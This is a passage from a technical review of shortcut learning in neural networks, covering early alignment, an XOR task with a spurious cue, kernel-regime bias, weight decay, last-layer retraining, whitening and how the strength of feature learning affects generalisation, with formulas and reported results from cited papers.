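The unit in the first row is part of the correct rule. The unit in the second row has relative weights of 6 for either background, 7 for warm and round, and −3 for cool and angular. The third has the weights of the shortcut direction calculated earlier for CD-3.

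On the complete task, the unit that ignores the background grows fastest of the three. This unit and its mirror image together cannot correctly classify warm angular and cool round objects, because the labels of these objects change with the background. The remaining errors then drive the growth of units specific to one context. This sequence fits both the always-active pathway of Jarvis and colleagues and the mixture of units in the blob task.

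On CD-3, the unit that adds the background is slightly ahead. This unit and its mirror image together classify every training trial correctly, which leaves no misclassified trials to favour context-specific units. The unit is also active on both backgrounds. The preference for reusing units across contexts, which speeds up learning on the complete task, may therefore help the shortcut on CD-3. This is a conjecture, because the calculation covers only three of many possible units and only the start of training.

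The loss function may also matter, since Flesch and colleagues and Jarvis and colleagues both used squared error, which the majority vote does not fully minimise.

A small change to the blob task would make it test for the shortcut. Suppose training leaves out the four blobs with a negative x and a positive y in both contexts. The average reward in the remaining trials is then 0.29 in context A and −0.29 in context B, and the context predicts the wrong sign of the reward for every blob left out. Training networks with scales of 0.01 and 3 this way would show whether the orthogonal code still forms when the context is a misleading cue, and which regime does better on the missing blobs.

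## When is a shortcut learned before the rule, and is it dropped later?

The growth rates calculated for CD-3 suggest that a shortcut can win because it grows first, but they describe only the start of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a similar result for a much longer stretch of training. Their ReLU network has to learn XOR while a simpler cue usually matches the label. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each step from a random batch of examples.)

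### An XOR rule and an unreliable cue

Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This is XOR, which no weighted sum of those two numbers can compute. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except in a fraction ε of the examples, called counterexamples. The remaining numbers are random noise.

Always following the rule gives perfect accuracy, and always following the cue gives an accuracy of 1 − ε. The network has one hidden layer, and both layers are trained together with the logistic loss. Every step uses new examples, so the network cannot get the counterexamples right by memorizing them.

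LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the cue wins when counterexamples are rare enough. After about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where the cue matches the label and to 0 on inputs where it does not. Both limits hold as d grows, with a probability that also tends to 1. The theorem makes these assumptions, for some large constant C:

- The share of counterexamples, ε, is much smaller than 1/log d.
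- Each hidden unit's weight vector starts with a length s between d^(−C/2) and 1/(log d)^(5C).
- The width is between (log d)⁵ and d^C.
- The batch size is much larger than d·(log d)⁶/s².
- The learning rate is between log(d)/d^C and 1/(log d)³.

The most important assumption is the first, that the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as d grows, although their number can still increase because the batches are so large. The required width is also far larger than the simulations used. For d = 100, (log d)⁵ is about 2,070, yet the cue dominated even in a simulated network with ten hidden units and ε = 0.1.

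Glasgow (2024) proved that the same kind of network learns XOR within about log(d)/η steps if there is no cue. The cue therefore delays learning the rule past the point when the network would otherwise have learned it. The theorem does not cover what happens after that.

### Why the cue gets ahead

The proof divides training into three phases.

| Phase | Approximate number of steps | What happens |
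|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log(d)/d)/η | In every unit, the weight on the cue takes the same sign as the readout weight |
| Ib | log(log d)/η | The cue weights grow exponentially until the network answers from the cue |
| II | (log(d)/log(log d) + log(1/s))/η | The cue weights grow more slowly, and the weights for XOR stay small |

The network learns the cue first because the cue alone correlates with the label. The product of label and cue averages 1 − 2ε over all examples. A typical hidden unit is active on half of the examples, so at first it receives a pull of about ½ − ε towards the cue, whatever its other weights are.

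For the first two inputs, the average of label times input is zero, so a unit is pulled towards XOR only to the extent that its random initial weights already favour one of the relevant combinations. Both components then grow exponentially, but the constant push on the XOR component is smaller by a factor of about √d, or about 100 when d = 10,000.

In phase II, the success of the cue slows down the learning of the rule. With the logistic loss, each example counts in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. Let P be the probability that the network gives to the answer the cue suggests. Examples that match the cue then have a weight of 1 − P, and counterexamples have a weight of P. The total pulls are

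(1 − ε)·(1 − P) − ε·P = 1 − ε − P on the cue

(1 − ε)·(1 − P) + ε·P on the XOR rule

Examples that match the cue and counterexamples pull in opposite directions on the cue but in the same direction on the rule. P starts at ½, so the initial pull on the rule is also ½. As P approaches 1, the many matching examples contribute almost nothing, and the counterexamples are too few to make up for this.

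LaBonte and Muthukumar need the assumption that ε is much smaller than 1/log d only in phase II, where it guarantees that the cue weights keep growing. Their analysis of phases Ia and Ib also holds for a constant ε below ½. Their proof that the network learns the cue first therefore requires much weaker conditions than their proof that the cue still dominates later.

### What happens when counterexamples stay common?

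With a constant ε, the pull on the cue reaches zero when P = 1 − ε. If the cue is right 90% of the time (ε = 0.1), its weights stop growing once the network is 90% confident in the cue's answer. The pull on the rule is then 2ε(1 − ε), which is small but not zero, so the rule's weights can still catch up.

LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long this takes for a single idealised unit. The part of the unit that codes XOR grows exponentially at a rate of

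R = 2ε(1 − ε)·log((1 − ε)/ε)

The table applies their formula to a unit whose XOR part starts at size 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, counted from when the cue weights stop growing.

| Share of counterexamples | Confidence in the cue | Pull on the rule | Time until the rule overtakes the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.18 | 18 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.020 | 84 |
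| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0020 | 571 |

In this model, a network trained with some counterexamples always loses its preference for the cue eventually, but if they are rare, this can take longer than any practical training time. Without counterexamples, as on CD-3, training does not push the network towards the rule in this way.

Simulations of whole networks support the first part of this account. When the share of counterexamples was large enough, the cue weights grew and then shrank, and in one run several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. The networks eventually classified both groups of examples correctly.

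However, the networks still used the cue. Their hidden units split into two subnetworks, one for the rule and one for the cue, and the rule subnetwork was larger when counterexamples were more common. Such a network classifies a counterexample correctly because the rule outweighs the cue, so its margin is smaller on counterexamples than on other inputs.

This evidence is preliminary. LaBonte and Muthukumar show individual training runs with 10 to 100 hidden units, and there is still no proof for a whole network with constant ε. But their results agree with earlier experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel, who also found that networks retain a misleading cue after learning the rule and use separate subnetworks for the two.

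### Why small initial weights lead to an early commitment

The cue's head start is one case of early alignment, in which hidden units with small initial weights tend to change direction before they grow. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) explains why they change direction first.

For squared error, a unit's input weights w at first change at the rate a·D, where a is the unit's readout weight. D is the sum of label times input over the examples that activate the unit, divided by the total number of training examples. If a is as small as w, the weights change slowly in absolute terms but quickly relative to their length. The time w takes to change direction is therefore roughly independent of the initialisation scale.

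The length of w grows exponentially at a rate of at most the length of D, so the time it takes to reach a size of about 1 is proportional to the logarithm of 1 over its initial size. For initial weights of 10⁻⁶, that logarithm is about 14.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that, if the initialisation scale is small enough, almost every unit either becomes inactive or aligns with an extremal vector. An extremal vector points in the same direction as the D of the examples that activate it, or in the opposite direction. The weighted directions calculated earlier for CD-3 are extremal. The cue in the XOR task is too, because a unit that responds only to the third number is active on half of the examples, and over these the average of label times input is zero for every other number.

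The theorem covers both squared error and the logistic loss, and the required scale does not depend on the width. It assumes that the data are continuously distributed and that the function guiding the turning has no saddle points. The slot inputs of CD-3 violate the first assumption, so the theorem does not cover them.

#### When the early direction is permanent

An example with three training points shows that a network may never drop what it learns early in training. The inputs are close to −1, 0 and 1, and the targets are close to 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU units can fit these points, but a network of any width fails to fit them if it is trained on squared error and its initial weights are small enough.

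All active units with a positive readout turn towards the same direction, in which they respond to all three points. They then act as a single linear unit, which can do no better than output about 2/3 everywhere. The error could still fall if some units with a positive readout responded only to the left or right point, but none do any more.

Units with a negative readout could help only by lowering the output at the middle point. A linear function that is positive in the middle is also positive on at least one side, so these units would lower the output there too. That would increase the error at least as much as the change in the middle would reduce it, so these units do not grow. The training error stays above zero forever.

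The same effect can also keep a network from fitting noise. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024), Boursier and Flammarion prove this for data that follow a linear rule with added noise. With on the order of d³·log d training examples or more, a network of any width ends up close to the ordinary least-squares fit. The proof needs restrictive assumptions about the data and the initial weights, but the experiments show the same result without them.

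In those experiments, networks with 10,000 hidden units and five-dimensional inputs stopped fitting the noise when the training set reached about 3,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the units pointed almost exactly along the least-squares direction or its opposite, compared with 31% with 500 examples.

Early alignment thus favours simple solutions, which helps only when the simple solution is the right one. It does not always determine the outcome, since some units in the XOR simulations learned the rule late in training. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview that also covers deep learning, notes that the approximation behind early alignment is valid only while the outputs are small. Extending these results to ReLU networks with more than two layers remains largely an open problem.

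### Fixed features can favour shortcuts too

According to the theory of kernel models, networks in the kernel regime can also learn shortcuts, even without early alignment, which requires hidden units to change direction.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets that let them vary the two separately. Each input combines a core feature, which indicates the right label 90% of the time, with a shortcut feature that is no more predictive. Multiplying the shortcut by a larger factor makes it more available.

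They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent because it carries information. The difference in reliance on the shortcut is the network's shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1. They found the following:

- When both features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one.
- When the shortcut was available enough, networks preferred it even though it was less predictive.
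- Models with one linear hidden layer were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to create a bias.
- Adding more layers increased the bias.

The linear models did so well because they cancel out the scale of their inputs. The two classes overlap, so there is one best linear classifier, and multiplying a feature by 10 only makes its best weight ten times smaller. A nonlinear network does not cancel out scale in this way.

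Hermann and colleagues explain the bias of ReLU networks with the neural tangent kernel, which stays fixed during training. They prove that an infinitely wide linear network is equally sensitive to both features, and that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a sets the feature's availability and μ grows with its predictivity.

For example, a predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04. The formula then predicts a bias towards the less predictive feature once its factor is 1.24 times the other feature's. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Its derivation assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

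The experiments show that ReLU networks have a shortcut bias, and the theory shows that fixed features are enough to produce one. The experiments did not compare training regimes.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) reach the same conclusion in another way in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They split a kernel model's predictions into independent patterns, which the model learns at different speeds. If most training examples share a shortcut, the shortcut's patterns have the largest eigenvalues, so the model learns them fastest.

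The shortcut can keep its advantage after training has converged. Lim and colleagues calculate this for a linear network, squared error and data in clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples, has its centre at distance r from the origin, and all clusters have variance σ², the weight on its direction is

π·r ÷ (σ² + π·r²)

For example, a shortcut cluster might contain 45% of the examples and a cluster of counterexamples 5%, both at distance 1. If σ² is 0.01, their weights are 0.98 and 0.83. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the shortcut direction has more than six times the weight of the counterexample direction. The linear networks of Hermann and colleagues were not biased, but this one is, because its bias comes from the number of examples that share the shortcut rather than from the scale of a feature.

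Both groups also tested image networks. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a dataset that mostly shows water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. The network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the bird larger, covering parts of the background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts in real image datasets were less predictive than the core features but more closely aligned with the largest eigenvalues.

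### Does weight decay make a network drop the shortcut?

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this drives networks from shortcuts to rules. They assume that a shortcut needs larger weights than the rule, so weight decay gradually pushes the network away from it. The delay should be proportional to

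log(V₁/V₂) ÷ (learning rate × weight decay)

where V₁ and V₂ are the total squared weights of the shortcut solution and the rule solution. Very weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, intermediate decay should remove it after a delay, and strong decay should prevent learning altogether.

Their main test adds coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images. Each of the ten classes has its own border colour, which appears on a fixed share of that class's training images. The rest have a border of a wrong colour. The table shows the accuracy of a small convolutional network on test images without borders.

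| Training images with the matching border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Accuracy falls as counterexamples become rarer, and drops to chance when there are none. This fits the analysis of the XOR task, but does not by itself support the proposed role of weight decay. The results for different strengths of weight decay, with 95% matching borders, do not support it either:

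| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 (weak) | 58% to 69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 (intermediate) | 55% to 58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 (strong) | 26% to 44% |

Networks trained with weak weight decay should have relied most on the border, but they did at least as well as those trained with intermediate decay. The larger ResNet-18 did show the expected peak, with accuracies of 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% at weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. Truong and Truong do not report repeated runs for this comparison. The predicted relation between weight decay and the length of the delay did not hold on CIFAR-10.

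The evidence is also small in scale. The main CIFAR-10 experiments consist of 13 runs, four of which repeat one setting with different random seeds. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background stayed between 7% and 10% at every strength of weight decay. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy on the hardest group fell slightly from 89.1% to 87.0% as weight decay increased. Truong and Truong attribute these negative results to the shortcut's weights being hard to separate from the rule's.

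In their theory, Truong and Truong define the shortcut as the solution with larger weights, but they justify the assumption that networks reach it first by saying that it has smaller weights. On CD-3 the shortcut does have the smaller total weight, so weight decay should reinforce it.

Their proof also covers only the period when the weights shrink. It treats the gradient of the training loss as zero, so all weights shrink by the same factor. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this rescales the output but doesn't change any answer. Something else, such as the remaining errors on counterexamples, has to turn the weights towards the rule.

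### Can a new last layer recover the rule?

If a network contains one subnetwork for the rule and another for the cue, changing the last layer's weights might be enough to remove the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting, a method based on this idea, keeps the hidden layers fixed and trains a new last layer on held-out examples in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. The cue does not predict the label in these examples, so using it would not improve the new layer's predictions.

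Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer on held-out examples helped even when those examples were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using two image and two text datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the network does worst.

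Their first hypothesis was that the features of training examples collapse to one point per class, while those of held-out examples stay spread out and allow a better classifier. They found no evidence for this. The collapse did not seem to occur in training runs of normal length, and the new readout approached the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly.

Balance explained the results much better. Retraining the last layer did no better than ordinary training when the held-out set had the same balance as the training set, but did much better when the held-out set was more balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, worst-group accuracy after retraining correlated above 0.9 with worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on equally balanced data of the same size.

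Methods that seem to work without information about the cue also balance the groups indirectly. For example, automatic feature reweighting weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γ·p), where p is the probability the original network gave the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Many low-p examples are counterexamples to the shortcut.

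Retraining the readout can succeed only if the features contain the rule in a usable form. The separate subnetworks in the XOR simulations meet this condition. Under the assumptions of LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, however, the weights for XOR have hardly grown, so the features would contain little information about XOR for a new readout to use.

Even a rule that the network has learned may be hard for the last layer to use. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces this problem to a step at the end of many convolutional networks that averages features over all positions in the image. Before this step, the features of an object and its background are separate because they come from different positions. Averaging mixes them, so deep feature reweighting cannot eliminate the reliance on the background. The paper proposes replacing the plain average with an attention-based one.

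The way a readout is fitted can also favour the shortcut. When a linear readout can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent's tendency towards small weights favours features that vary strongly. The linear models of Hermann and colleagues avoided this bias because their classes overlapped, but perfect separation is often possible when there are many features.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove this advantage by first whitening the features, which means rotating and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening requires no information about the shortcut. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, the cue matched the label in 90% of cases and was five times as large as the core feature. The ordinary readout relied on the cue and used noise features to fit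 the examples where the cue and label disagreed.

After whitening, the readout relied mostly on the core feature. Holstege and colleagues derive formulas for the resulting weights in very large datasets with more noise features than examples. With the simulation's settings, the core feature has about 46 times as much influence as the cue. Whitening also improved robustness on standard datasets, and it can improve deep feature reweighting when combined with it.

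None of these methods can make up for missing counterexamples. Deep feature reweighting needs examples of every combination of label and cue, and whitening cannot distinguish the rule from a shortcut that fits every training example equally well. Retraining a readout on a balanced version of CD-3 would require adding the objects held out for the test.

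## Does stronger feature learning always improve generalisation?

Feature-learning networks can solve tasks that kernel models cannot, and they often need fewer examples. Whether more feature learning is always better depends on what "more" and "better" mean.

The strength of feature learning is how much the features change during training. This is separate from how well the features fit the task, and neither determines how the network behaves on data unlike its training set. For example, a network that reaches the two-unit shortcut solution for CD-3 from tiny initial weights has changed its features almost completely. It makes no errors on the kinds of trial seen in training but gets every held-out trial wrong.

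Most research on the strength of feature learning measures ordinary test error, the error on new examples from the same source as the training examples.

### An intermediate strength can do best

Yeom and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning by multiplying the network's output by a constant c and dividing the learning rate by c. A smaller c means stronger feature learning. In a network with one hidden layer, c = 1/16 has the same effect as starting from weights a quarter as large.

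Yeom and colleagues trained VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They combined many values of c with many learning rates, ran each setting three times, and compared only settings in which every run classified more than 99% of the training images correctly. All four networks did best at an intermediate strength. Tuning the learning rate alone gave one network 53.57% accuracy on new CIFAR-100 images, while c = 1/16 gave it 59.76%.

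The default setting was therefore too close to the kernel regime, and strengthening feature learning helped by about six percentage points before it started to hurt. Finding the best strength helped more on harder data in an experiment with artificial photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers made the images more varied by increasing the number of random inputs to the image generator from 32 to 64 and then 128.

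Each reported accuracy is the network's highest on the test images during training, so it is slightly optimistic. However, stopping a ResNet-18's training at the lowest error on separate validation images gave the same best c. All runs used plain gradient descent on small batches, without weight decay or altered copies of the training images. Adding these common techniques could change both the best strength and the size of the gain.

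### How weights can align too closely

To explain the intermediate optimum, Yeom and colleagues analyse a ReLU network with one hidden layer and the logistic loss. Each input is a fixed signal direction multiplied by the label, 1 or −1, plus random noise. They assume that training examples of the same class point in similar directions and examples of different classes point in opposing ones. Under this assumption, each hidden unit soon responds to only one class or to neither.

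The units for a class turn towards the average of its training examples. Let ψ be the cosine of the angle between a unit's weights and this average. While the outputs are still small, ψ grows at least at a rate proportional to

1 − ν·α − ψ²

where α is the initialisation scale and ν is a constant that depends on the data and the width. This rate stays positive until ψ² reaches 1 − ν·α, at which point the sine of the angle is √(ν·α). Initial weights that are 100 times smaller can therefore bring the unit about ten times closer to the average.

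Once the loss starts to fall, the direction hardly changes. Yeom and colleagues derive this only approximately, but their simulations agree. So the direction when training stops is roughly the one produced in the early phase. Earlier theory describes the direction after infinitely long training, which can be quite different.

Because of noise, the average of the training examples differs from the true signal. This leads to two sources of error:

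- With a very small α, the weights lie in a narrow cone around the average. If the true signal lies outside the cone, even the best direction inside it causes avoidable errors. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment.
- With a larger α, the cone widens and may include the true signal, but the weights can also end up further from the signal than the average is. This is over-fitting.

Their simulation used 50 training examples in 128 dimensions, with a signal of length 1.5 and noise of standard deviation 1 in each dimension. By a hand calculation, the average of 25 examples from one class points about 56° away from the signal. A linear classifier using this direction has an error rate of 20%, compared with 7% for the true direction. The simulated networks had 64 hidden units and were trained until the training loss reached 0.05. They made the fewest errors at an intermediate α.

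The theorem is weaker than this result because it only shows that an upper limit on the error is lowest at an intermediate α, which does not prove that the error is too. If all signal directions are equally likely, the best estimate in this model is the average of label times input over both classes, so moving away from that average helps only by luck. A network could still improve on the average of one class by also using the other class. With all 50 examples, the error of the linear classifier falls from 20% to 15%. This may contribute to the optimum in the simulation, but Yeom and colleagues did not test it.

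The trade-off depends on the amount of data. With abundant data, the average approaches the true signal and the best α tends to zero, so stronger feature learning is better. The theory suggests that the best c shrinks at least as fast as 1/(n²·h), where n is the number of training examples and h is the width. In five-layer convolutional networks, the best c followed this trend closely.

### When the inputs have no useful structure

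Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, ask which data make learned features useful. They take a single gradient step in a very wide linear network, freeze the resulting features, and fit a ridge regression on them. The target is a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The inputs vary equally in every direction except one, where they vary more.

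The step changes the prediction in a simple way:

f(x) with learned features = b·f(x) with initial features

where b is at least 1 and is the same for every x. Ridge regression makes predictions too small, and the learned features scale them up again. This corrects some of the shrinkage but also amplifies noise.

Whether the exchange helps depends on the direction in which the inputs vary most. If there is no such direction, or if it is unrelated to the target, no strength of feature learning beats the initial features with a well-chosen ridge penalty. If the variance along it is large enough and it is relevant enough to the target, learned features can do better. For example, suppose there is one training example for every five input dimensions, and this direction has 11 times the variance of the others. Bhandarkar and Hanin's formula then guarantees an advantage when the signal-to-noise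 ratio is between 0.13 and 0.48.

Since b is positive, the sign of the prediction never changes. If this model were used as a classifier, its feature learning could improve the size of the output but could not create or remove a shortcut.

### Strong changes and good features

A network can also change its features a great deal without learning anything useful. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, define the quality of a network's features by their effect, as

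test error of the tangent-kernel model − test error of the trained network

A large positive value means that learning features helped. Its size depends on the task. One target takes 30 inputs, each 1 or −1, and sums eight terms, each of which is a single input or a product of several. The terms form a "staircase", meaning they can be ordered so that each adds at least one new input. From about 1,000 training examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude below those of the kernel model. On CIFAR-10, the two performed similarly up to about 10,000 images.

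The researchers then checked whether common measures of strength reflect this quality. They trained networks on the true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so a measure of quality should clearly distinguish the two cases.

On CIFAR-10, the change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled labels. On the staircase target, the change was larger for true labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but this difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, although the test error stayed almost the same. The number of last-layer features needed to reproduce 95% of the network's output did not distinguish them on either task, even though the test loss with 20,000 staircase examples was 6.4 for shuffled labels and 0.0000002 for true ones.

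These results show that a large change in features does not guarantee good features. A network may also need new features to memorise shuffled labels, so the results do not rule out that the strength of feature learning affects performance on a given task. In the test with the larger output, Göring and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that largely ignores the overall size of the gradient. A large output multiplier therefore does not push the network towards the kernel regime as directly as it does with plain gradient descent.

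One measure did follow the test error closely on the staircase target. It counts how many of the last layer's features are needed to reproduce the target function, rather than the network's own output. The quality of the features can therefore be measured this way only when the target function is already known.

Even this notion of quality is based on ordinary test error. If a cue predicts the label in both the training and test data, a feature that encodes the cue lowers the error and counts as good.

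### What the two-regime label hides

Networks with equally useful features for one task can organise them differently, and this can affect how well the features transfer to other data. Chou and colleagues project the clouds of hidden responses for different classes onto random subspaces and look for the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear readout can still separate them. The number of classes divided by this number of dimensions is the capacity, and a higher capacity means that the clouds are easier to separate. Approximately,

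capacity = (1 + 1/R²) ÷ D

where R is the radius of a cloud relative to its distance from the origin, and D is the number of directions in which it effectively spreads. Suppose R = 1 and D = 8, which gives a capacity of 0.25. Halving the radius raises it to 0.625, and so does reducing the dimension to 3.2.

Networks with one hidden layer used both methods. As feature learning became stronger, the radius and dimension both shrank. When it became stronger still, the dimension kept shrinking but the radius grew again. All of these networks would count as "rich". In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, the clouds also reorganised in several stages, although accuracy had quickly levelled off.

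How much a network's features change during training also depends on where they start. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks on neuroscience tasks and varied the rank of the initial recurrent weights, which limits how many independent patterns those weights can transmit. Low-rank networks started with lower capacity and gained more during training, but all the networks ended with about the same capacity. If feature learning were measured by the amount of change, the low-rank networks would count as stronger feature learners, even though their final features were no easier to separate.

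To test how features transfer, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained a new linear readout to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, which shares no images with CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose with the strength of feature learning up to an inverse output multiplier of about 0.1, then dropped sharply at about 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed no such drop, even when the images had added noise, fog or blur. The drop on CIFAR-100 had different geometric causes in the two architectures, as it came with a larger radius in VGG-11 and a larger dimension in ResNet-18.

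The networks with the strongest feature learning still worked on distorted images of familiar classes, but their features were less useful for new classes, so "data unlike the training set" is too broad a category.

In a follow-up, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this failure using only the original classes. Across five families of image networks with almost equal accuracy on those classes, lower cloud dimension and lower utility, a second geometric measure, each predicted worse transfer to new classes.

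The follow-up also examined 20 network designs that are publicly available in two trained versions. The newer version always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, the large image dataset used for training. Where the older version had higher dimension and utility, it transferred better. This is evidence that lower dimension and utility can warn of worse transfer, but it doesn't show that they cause it, because the two versions were trained with different methods.

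Chou and colleagues compare such overspecialised features to shortcuts. The two problems differ because an overspecialised network has discarded information that a new task needs, while a network with a shortcut relies on information that causes errors on the original task. In the CIFAR-100 test, the new readout is also trained on correct labels for the new classes, so it does not have to keep any cue that the original readout used.

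### A setting where the kernel learner can win

Features adapted to the task are not always the best choice, even for ordinary test error. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares a kernel learner and a feature learner on in-context learning, where a trained model infers a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contains examples of a function and one further point at which the model must predict the function's value. The function is a single-index target, which depends on its input x only through one weighted sum, a·x, and the direction a differs between tasks.

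Both learners have one attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. The kernel learner converts each x into fixed nonlinear features and then applies attention. The feature learner applies attention to x directly and then passes the result through a learned nonlinear function. The comparison is therefore between two architectures rather than two training regimes of one ReLU network.

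In the main experiment, x had 32 dimensions and the kernel learner used 559 fixed features, enough to express the target exactly. Its attention layer had 559² = 312,481 trainable weights, compared with 32² = 1,024 for the feature learner. All training prompts came from a pool of only 24 tasks, with 1,024 examples per prompt. The table shows the squared error on tasks from this pool and on new tasks.

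| Training prompts | Learner | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With enough prompts, the kernel learner became better on familiar tasks but remained much worse on new ones. A likely reason is that 24 tasks can cover at most 24 directions. That is three quarters of the 32 input dimensions, but only 4% of the 559 dimensions in which the kernel learner represents a task.

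These numbers come from single training runs, but they agree well with theoretical predictions. The theory also identifies other conditions that can favour the kernel learner:

- The number of training prompts is close to 32² = 1,024. The feature learner then has just enough weights to fit them all, and its error peaks.
- The prompts contain far more or far fewer examples at test time than in training. The feature learner's final nonlinear function suits only the training length.
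- The prompts are long in both training and testing, and the fixed features can express the target.

A larger pool of tasks removes the kernel learner's advantage on familiar tasks. The new tasks come from the same distribution as the pool, and Gu and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in distribution. Their comparison therefore covers memorising tasks and generalising to similar ones, but not shortcuts.

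### What over-alignment could mean for shortcuts

None of the comparisons in this section included a cue that predicts the label in training but misleads at test time. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers such a cue, but it assumes small initial weights throughout, so it cannot show whether weaker feature learning would help.

Over-alignment suggests a connection because, on CD-3, weights that align closely with the average of label times input would produce the context shortcut, as calculated earlier. This is only an analogy, because CD-3 violates the main assumption of Yeom and colleagues. Many of its trials with opposite labels share components, so they do not point in opposing directions.

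The analogy also fails as the amount of data grows. In the model of Yeom and colleagues, noise makes the average wrong, and more examples correct it. On CD-3, the average is wrong because one kind of object is missing, so more copies of the same 54 trials don't change it. Weaker alignment won't necessarily help either. According to the earlier hand calculation for the tangent kernel, a network in the kernel regime also takes the shortcut if it maximises the margin.
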